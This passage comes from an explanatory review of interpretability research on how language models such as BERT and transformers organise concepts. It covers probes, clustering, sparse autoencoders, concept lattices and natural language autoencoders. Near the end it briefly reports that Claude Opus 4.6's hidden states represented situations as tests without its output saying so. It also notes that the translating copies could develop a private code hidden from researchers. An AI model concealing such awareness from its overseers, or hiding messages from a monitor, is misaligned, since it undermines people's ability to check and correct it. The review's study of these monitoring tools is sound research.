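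As a smaller example, suppose two switches are each equally likely to be up or down, and a report describes both. Half the time the report is accurate, and half the time it is one of the four possible reports chosen at random. After the report "both up", the probability that both really are up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each of the other three combinations has a probability of 0.125, so each switch is up with probability 0.75. Someone who stored only these two probabilities would lose the dependence between the switches, and would calculate 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for both being up instead of 0.625.

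At every noise level (the share of tokens replaced), the transformers' hidden states collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, they stayed close to the factored form throughout training. With 10% or more, the number of dimensions eventually grew, and it grew more at higher noise levels. Even when half the tokens were random, the final pattern was closer to a factored encoding than to a joint one.

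Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning they tend to learn factored solutions even when others fit the data better. The early collapse to a factored encoding might instead occur because the relations between processes are harder to learn and improve prediction less. Tracking each process separately probably provides most of the available improvement, and gradient descent often learns the most useful patterns first. Recurrent networks also tended towards factoring, though less sharply as they got larger, so any such bias is not unique to transformers.

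The experiment doesn't show that a small amount of data is enough. Each training step used 25,000 sequences of eight tokens, or 200,000 tokens, so 1,000 steps used about 200 million. That is twice the upper estimate of the number of words from which a person learns a first language, and the artificial world is far simpler than English.

Shai and colleagues expect larger models to factor too, because a joint encoding quickly becomes impossible. For 20 three-state processes, it would need almost 3.5 billion dimensions, while a factored encoding would need 40. This is a strong argument against a complete joint encoding, but not against the collection of local rules that Kumar and colleagues worry about, which is neither joint nor factored and could also fit in a limited space.

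Shai and colleagues measured only the arrangement of hidden states, whereas Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights that produce them. A network could store five tidy sets of probabilities and still update them through many overlapping rules, as the Othello model may do with its record of the board. To test this, researchers would have to alter one process's encoding and check whether the predictions for the other four stay the same.

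### Objects on a board

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) did include interventions in an earlier study, *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*. They trained three-layer transformers to fill in hidden squares on small boards. Each board had a uniform background and one or more objects, which were fixed arrangements of tokens. The same token could occur in several objects, much as a circle could be an eye in one drawing and a wheel in another, so the network had to use the surrounding tokens to identify which object a token belonged to.

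In the last attention layer, different tokens from the same object had similar representations, while copies of the same token in different objects had become less similar. In the layers where this grouping was strongest, a probe trained to identify the object from visible tokens also worked perfectly on hidden ones, so the network evidently used the same encoding of the object for both. When some objects came in two slightly different versions, a probe trained on one version also worked on the other.

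Ferry and colleagues then swapped the encodings of two objects. If the representation of object A's hidden centre encodes "part of A", replacing that with "part of B" should make the network fill in the token from the centre of B, and it did. In the examples they describe in detail, swapping the 10 to 20 most relevant of the representation's 64 numbers was enough, compared with about 40 when the numbers were chosen at random. When they looked for directions instead of individual numbers, swapping just one often worked. The swap still worked, though slightly less well, when they replaced the encoding with an average over many tokens from object B, so the network was responding to the object and not just to a copied token.

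To fill in a token, the network also needs the token's position within the object. Probes for the object worked perfectly at positions they had not been trained on, and probes for position were more than 80% accurate on objects they had not been trained on. The two encodings were therefore largely independent, as they should be in a world where any object can appear anywhere.

Ferry and colleagues call their network "vanilla", but they altered the standard design to keep a token's position on the board separate from the rest of its representation. This may have made factoring easier. It doesn't fully explain the factoring, though, because the network still had to infer position within an object, which is different from position on the board.

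Some boards contained larger objects made of four smaller ones. When training hid only scattered squares, the network did not form a clear encoding of the larger objects, because the visible parts of a small object were enough to complete it. When training sometimes hid an entire small object, the network had to infer it from the other three, and it formed an encoding of the larger object. Replacing this encoding with that of another large object made the network fill in the corresponding part of that other object. The boards contained the same objects in both cases, so the network's learning of the concept depended on whether the task required it.

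This may also help explain why the skull network is disordered. Colouring the skull's pixels did not require the network to relate one side to the other.

### Training for order

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce order, researchers can try to reward it directly. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on the skull experiment, are also among the researchers behind such a method. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second network that they call a unified factored organiser. It is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input down to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Here the input is the activity of the main network, whose training minimises

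$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The first term measures errors on the task, the second measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the main network's activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so reducing the second term pushes the main network's activity to become more regular. The autoencoder learns mainly from the activity it already reconstructs best. If it learned from everything, it could adapt to the irregular patterns and remove the pressure to change them.

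On the Picbreeder butterfly, the successful runs produced visibly more symmetric neurons than ordinary training did. But the results depended on the random starting weights, and both networks that Sheppard and colleagues present as successes drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them also had many redundant neurons. Its patterns were regular, but a unified network would not need so many versions of the same pattern, so compressibility and order are related but not the same.

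Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. It learned these quickly but solved the others only much later, another case of grokking.

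The table shows the median number of steps before the network solved at least 99% of the unseen problems. The number of successful runs out of eight is in brackets. Weight decay, a standard technique that pushes weights towards zero, is known to speed up grokking. The autoencoder compressed either the activity of one component across many problems or the activity of a whole layer on one problem.

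| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| One attention weight, many problems | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
| A layer's attention weights, one problem | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| One neuron, many problems | 48,000 (7) | No median (1) |
| A layer's neurons, one problem | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

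The best version was 12 times faster than weight decay alone. Without weight decay it was 114 times faster than ordinary training, although two of its eight runs never succeeded. These speedups are measured in steps, and each step takes more computation because a second network is also being trained. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned their method by trial and error, but chose a weight decay setting that made ordinary training succeed reliably in about 100,000 steps.

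It is less clear that the speedup came from a better-organised network. An untrained autoencoder with random weights still cut the time from 98,000 steps to 33,000 when it compressed a layer's attention weights. Forcing the activity into a few dimensions therefore helped a lot, even without a learned model of what regular activity looks like. Sheppard and colleagues did not test whether the faster networks reused a single encoding where ordinary ones had several.

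Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They then removed the parts of the network that a given task did not need. One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the network that did this used one signal to mark quotation marks and another to show whether they were single or double. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text.

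That is close to a factored solution, and simple enough for a person to follow completely. But at a given model size, sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand and the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse connections also don't guarantee a unified concept, because a network could have a separate small, easily understood circuit for each context.

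### Open problems in mathematics as a test

Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture should do the most harm at what they call the borderlands of human knowledge, where little is written. A model can cover a topic with special cases if it has plenty of examples, but with few examples it needs general principles. If those principles are fractured, the model may not apply them where they are needed, so Kumar and colleagues expect it to handle new material clumsily.

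Mathematics has since provided a demanding test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than djbinder counted for 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the analysis found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

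It is hard to call this clumsiness. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that disorder inside language models would keep them from contributing to research mathematics was wrong. But the results test only part of the prediction. Kumar and colleagues were most concerned about subjects on which little has been written, whereas the problems that papers mention most often have large literatures, with partial results and techniques that a model can learn from. A count of solved problems also leaves out the failed attempts.

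The proofs also do not show how the models that found them are organised. A system can make many attempts and keep only those that pass a check, which works unusually well in mathematics because a computer can verify a formal proof. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. A model with many unreliable fragments of knowledge could therefore find a proof even if any single attempt would nearly always fail. A model with well-organised concepts might need far fewer attempts, but the finished proof would look the same.

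Kumar and colleagues' use of behavioural evidence has a related weakness. They count GPT-3's mistake with the chickens as evidence of fracture, but when GPT-4 gets the same sum right, they say the fracture may still be there, hidden by better coverage. That caution is reasonable after the skull experiment, but it means that no number of correct answers could refute the hypothesis, so wrong answers alone can't do much to establish it. A more direct test would be to alter how the model encodes a mathematical concept in one kind of problem and see whether its work on other kinds changes in the same way.

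## Finding concepts without choosing them in advance

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers have named and labelled beforehand. If BERT sorted words in a way that no linguist had considered, probing would miss it. A probe for nouns can also succeed when the model's own categories are much finer than "noun". With other methods, researchers look for patterns in the hidden states first and then name them.

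### Grouping hidden states

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) collected BERT-base's hidden state for each of about 210,000 words from news sentences. They left out very rare words, very common words, and function words such as *the*. Their clustering algorithm starts with each hidden state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. They stopped it at 1,000 groups.

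Three annotators read the words in 279 of the last layer's groups, along with the sentences they came from, and judged 243 of the groups (87%) meaningful. Some groups were finer than any standard scheme. Part-of-speech schemes have one label for all numbers, but BERT grouped decimal percentages separately from decimal amounts of money. Other groups would have been hard to anticipate. One contained *Moms*, *Granny*, *Nanny* and *housekeeping*, which came from a sentence about the good housekeeping of welfare staff.

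Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 groups with existing categories. They counted a match when 90% of a group's words had the same label.

| Existing categories | Matching groups out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical categories | 87 |
| Phrase types | 63 |
| WordNet, a database of word meanings | 39 |

Using nine broad parts of speech instead of the detailed ones raised the first figure to about 50%. So about half of BERT's groups fit within one broad part of speech, such as nouns or verbs, and the rest mix several.

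Many clusters, such as hyphenated adjectives or capitalised names of places in Germany, combined several properties. A perfectly factored encoding would also produce such clusters, so they don't show that the concepts are entangled. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for plurals and 0 for singulars, and the second is 1 for animals and 0 for tools. Then *dogs* is at (1, 1), *dog* at (0, 1), *hammers* at (1, 0) and *hammer* at (0, 0). Clustering would find four groups, each combining grammatical number with a kind of thing, even though the two concepts have separate coordinates.

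Groups of words also reveal little about how BERT represents whole sentences. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, tested whether BERT's sentence representations capture systematic differences in meaning. For each of 6,507 sentences, they took both BERT's output for a special token at the start of the input and the hidden states of the sentence's main word, usually a verb. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They read the sentences at both ends of the first five directions.

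Nikolaev and Padó found mostly shallow patterns and saw little sign of principled semantic properties. At layer 3, the main directions picked out particular verbs, such as *have* and *said*. At layer 6, one direction had commands at one end, and another had verbs of creation such as *make* and *build*. Even at layer 11, the first direction correlated with sentence length (0.57), with recipes and other technical instructions at one end.

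That is evidence against a tidy hierarchy from grammar to meaning, but the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the most important. Hao and Linzen reversed BERT's choice of verb forms by changing eight directions out of 768, and such directions may not be among the five with the most variation. The special token is also a poor place to look for meaning, because BERT's training used it to judge whether one sentence follows another, and the type and length of a sentence are useful for that.

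### Rewriting a hidden state as a sum of features

Clustering puts each hidden state in a single group, whereas a sparse autoencoder can list several properties at once. It is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. It first turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of numbers:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(Wh+b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number $f_i$ measures how active one "feature" is. The autoencoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's activity:

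$$\hat h=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where $c$ is a learned constant. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises active features, so most are zero for any given word, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

A feature is therefore a learned direction and a measure of how active that direction is. It has no name until someone reads the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. Brinkmann and colleagues used autoencoders of this kind to find their shared grammatical features.

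The penalty affects which features the autoencoder learns. In the example with dogs and hammers, an autoencoder could rebuild *dogs* from a "plural" feature with direction (1, 0) and an "animal" feature with direction (0, 1), each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use one "plural animal" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activity of only 1.41. Both options rebuild the hidden state equally well, but the second has a lower penalty. An autoencoder can therefore merge concepts that the model represents separately, especially if they often occur together.

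The rebuilt hidden states also leave something out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time replace the hidden states at one layer of a language model, the model's predictions usually become as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part could include some of the disorder that researchers are looking for.

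### Patterns that appear too easily

People assign meanings to features, neurons and groups by looking for patterns in examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading this can be. They studied BERT's last hidden state for the special token at the start of each sentence, treating each of its 768 numbers as a neuron. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

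Any one of these datasets alone would have suggested a clear but misleading meaning for neuron 221. To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were random.

| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Those that most activated a neuron | 80% |
| Those furthest along a random direction | 82% |
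| Random sentences | 14% |

Neurons did no better than random directions. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to include close neighbours. The pattern comes from that neighbourhood rather than from the direction. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to different neighbourhoods in different datasets. Human imagination also contributes, since some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

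Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset's sentences into five bands by a neuron's activity, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In about 1.6% of the combinations of neuron and word, the trend went in the same direction in all four datasets. If the datasets were unrelated, you would expect about 0.06%, based on the rates in each dataset alone. The words with the most consistent trends were common ones such as *can*, *is* and *was*, so these directions may reflect style or sentence type as much as meaning.

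Dalvi and colleagues' 87% is far above the 14% for random sentences, so their annotators probably didn't imagine most of the patterns. But all their text was news, and other text might produce different groups.

A second check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues as showing that sparse autoencoders can find plausible-looking features in such transformers. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time made so many comparisons that, by chance, some regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions.

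A transformer with random weights still has a different embedding for each word, and the same word tends to get similar hidden states in different sentences. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a word, or for a phrase that often recurs, even if the network has learned nothing. As with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, the useful measure is how much better the trained network does than the random one.

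The evidence for Brinkmann and colleagues' features goes beyond plausible names. Changing a feature often changed the tense or number of a translation as predicted, and a random network can't translate. Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of random networks, but this is less of a concern when an edit has a specific, predicted effect on something the model does well.

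### Are neurons already clear enough?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. A neuron's activity has two directions, or poles, one positive and one negative. Cammarata estimates that in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

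Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started by detecting one concept and expanded from there. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who looked only at the finished neuron might easily conclude that it detected an arbitrary mix of things.

The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activity counts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) replied that the choice of dataset determines how hard a model is to interpret, which is close to Bolukbasi and colleagues' point. But the two sets of results need not conflict, because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the separate numbers in a hidden state, while Cammarata looked at neurons inside the layers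 of a much newer and larger model.

Even if Cammarata is right, a concept could be fractured across several clear neurons, such as one for plural nouns after *the* and another for plural verbs.

### How concepts relate to each other

An orderly system of concepts should also have orderly relations. A raven is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a model could reuse what it encodes about animals when it represents ravens. Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, looked for such relations in BERT's attention. They compared true category pairs, as in "I like ravens and other animals", with two kinds of false pair, as in "I like ravens and other people" and "I like ravens and other crows". A linear classifier given the attention weights between the two nouns identified the type of pair correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the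 researchers had chosen the relation in advance, and the classifier may have detected only that BERT responds differently to odd sentences.

In later work on how concepts are arranged in space, Park and colleagues (2025) treated categories as regions and found that hierarchies correspond to right angles. For example, if *animal* is at (2, 0) and *bird* is at (2, 1), the step from *animal* to *bird* is (0, 1), which is at right angles to *animal*. The representation of *bird* therefore keeps everything in *animal* and adds something of its own. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on this study.

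Xiong objects that this approach defines a category by its members and leaves out the attributes that they share. In Xiong's account, each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. An object with hidden state $v$ has the attribute if

$$v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m$$

A concept is the region where all its attributes pass their thresholds. Eagles have all the attributes of birds plus some of their own, so the region for *eagle* lies inside the region for *bird*.

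To test this, Xiong took words from five domains of WordNet and had GPT-4o choose the attributes and decide which objects have them. The test then measured how well directions in three models recovered these attributes. To find out which concepts contain others, Xiong gave each concept a profile $\pi$, with one number for how strongly it matches each attribute, and calculated

$$\text{Inclusion}(A\text{ in }B)=\frac{\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{\pi_B(m)}\big)\,\sigma\big(\pi_A(m)\big)}{\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{\pi_B(m)}\big)}$$

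where $\sigma$ is the squashing function from earlier. The score is high if $A$ has the attributes that are strongest in $B$. Suppose the attributes are "has feathers" and "hunts", with a profile of (0.8, −0.6) for *bird* and (0.6, 0.8) for *eagle*. The score is 0.66 for "eagles are birds" and 0.51 for "birds are eagles", so the formula gets the order right.

The table shows F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with those for random directions in brackets.

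| Domain | Attributes | Which concept contains which |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 (45.3) | 77.1 (47.3) |
| Plants | 82.4 (47.3) | 70.4 (47.6) |
| Food | 80.1 (46.4) | 75.4 (33.3) |
| Events | 71.5 (48.6) | 68.3 (50.2) |
| Cognition | 75.0 (50.1) | 69.6 (49.8) |

Gemma did about as well and Mistral somewhat worse. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did only a little better with physical things but much better with events and cognition.

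The "lattice" in the title is a system in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that contains both and a broadest concept that both contain. Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice. But any table of objects and attributes also produces one, even a table filled in at random, so evidence about whether a model is organised has to come from the scores rather than the proof.

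The scores show that the hidden states contain much of the information needed to rebuild the hierarchy. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat, and Xiong's main comparisons do not include an untrained network or ordinary word embeddings. The names can also reveal where a concept belongs in the hierarchy, since one name for a German shepherd is "German shepherd dog".

Combining concepts worked less well than Xiong suggests. The method returned sensible terms for what *eagle* and *falcon* have in common, such as *raptor* and *bird*. The overlap of *horse* and *zebra* should contain only things that are both, but none of the top results was a zebra: they were *horse*, *pony*, *stallion*, *mare* and *foal*.

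### Different models, similar maps

Different language models arrange concepts in similar ways, which suggests that the arrangement is not an accident of training. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 models from six families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Because the models' hidden states have different coordinates, the researchers made a table for each model of how similar every pair of words is, then measured how well the tables of two models matched on a scale from 0 to 1. At the same relative depth, the match was above 0.7 for most pairs of models.

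This result passes a stricter check than Xiong's. Scrambling the words of the prompts around each concept substantially lowered the match, as did replacing one of the models with older word embeddings. The shared arrangement therefore depends on how the models process context, not just on which words occur together in text.

Hu and colleagues also studied how context changes a concept by comparing a word's hidden state in a neutral prompt with its hidden state in prompts about, for example, a typical situation for the concept or the feelings it evokes. The hidden states didn't all move in the same direction, as they would if such a prompt added the same thing to every concept, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction captures the change. But by their measure of spread, the typical movement was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated movements would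 be about 90 degrees from it. Much of the change is therefore common to all the concepts. The rest depends on the concept, which seems reasonable because a typical situation for a hammer has little in common with one for a lake.

The part that varies is also similar between models. If *lake* moves in much the same way as *river* in Qwen, Hu and colleagues would predict that it does so in Llama too, even if both words move in a completely different direction there. Such predictions are clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge also matched the movements in the largest Qwen model more closely (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was only 0.31 and not significant.

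A shared arrangement is unlikely to be an accident, but it could still be untidy, because models trained on similar text could learn the same fragments and special cases. Hu and colleagues measured similarity but did not edit the hidden states, so their results also don't show how the models use this arrangement.

### Translating hidden states into text

All these methods describe parts of a model, but the field originally aimed to describe the whole. Two leading groups now give that goal less priority. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had tried to break networks down into understandable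 components and explain how these work together. Lindsey says that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May, describes one way to find concepts without choosing them in advance. The researchers used two copies of the language model they were studying. They trained the first to turn a hidden state into a written description, and the second to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of English in place of the list of active features. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal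 cases in which the model's hidden states represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code, or the description could include a plausible guess based on the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

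Good translations would reveal little about whether the model's concepts are unified. Like a linear probe, the first copy could learn to treat separate encodings of "plural" for nouns and verbs as one, and write "plural" for both. The description would be correct, but it would make the model's concepts look more unified than they are. It also wouldn't show which directions it came from.

The difficulty of describing a network completely is equally weak evidence that its concepts are disorganised. A network could reuse every concept perfectly and still contain too many for anyone to list. Lindsey's reasons for the change are also partly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and the team needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened. Cammarata, looking at much the same kind of model, instead expects the study of individual neurons and circuits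 to go much further than researchers had feared.

The second copy in a natural language autoencoder could provide a more direct test. Researchers could change "singular" to "plural" in a description, use the second copy to turn the new description back into a hidden state, and put that state into the model. They could then compare how the hidden state changes across nouns, verbs and different kinds of sentence to see whether one English word corresponds to one direction in the model or to several.
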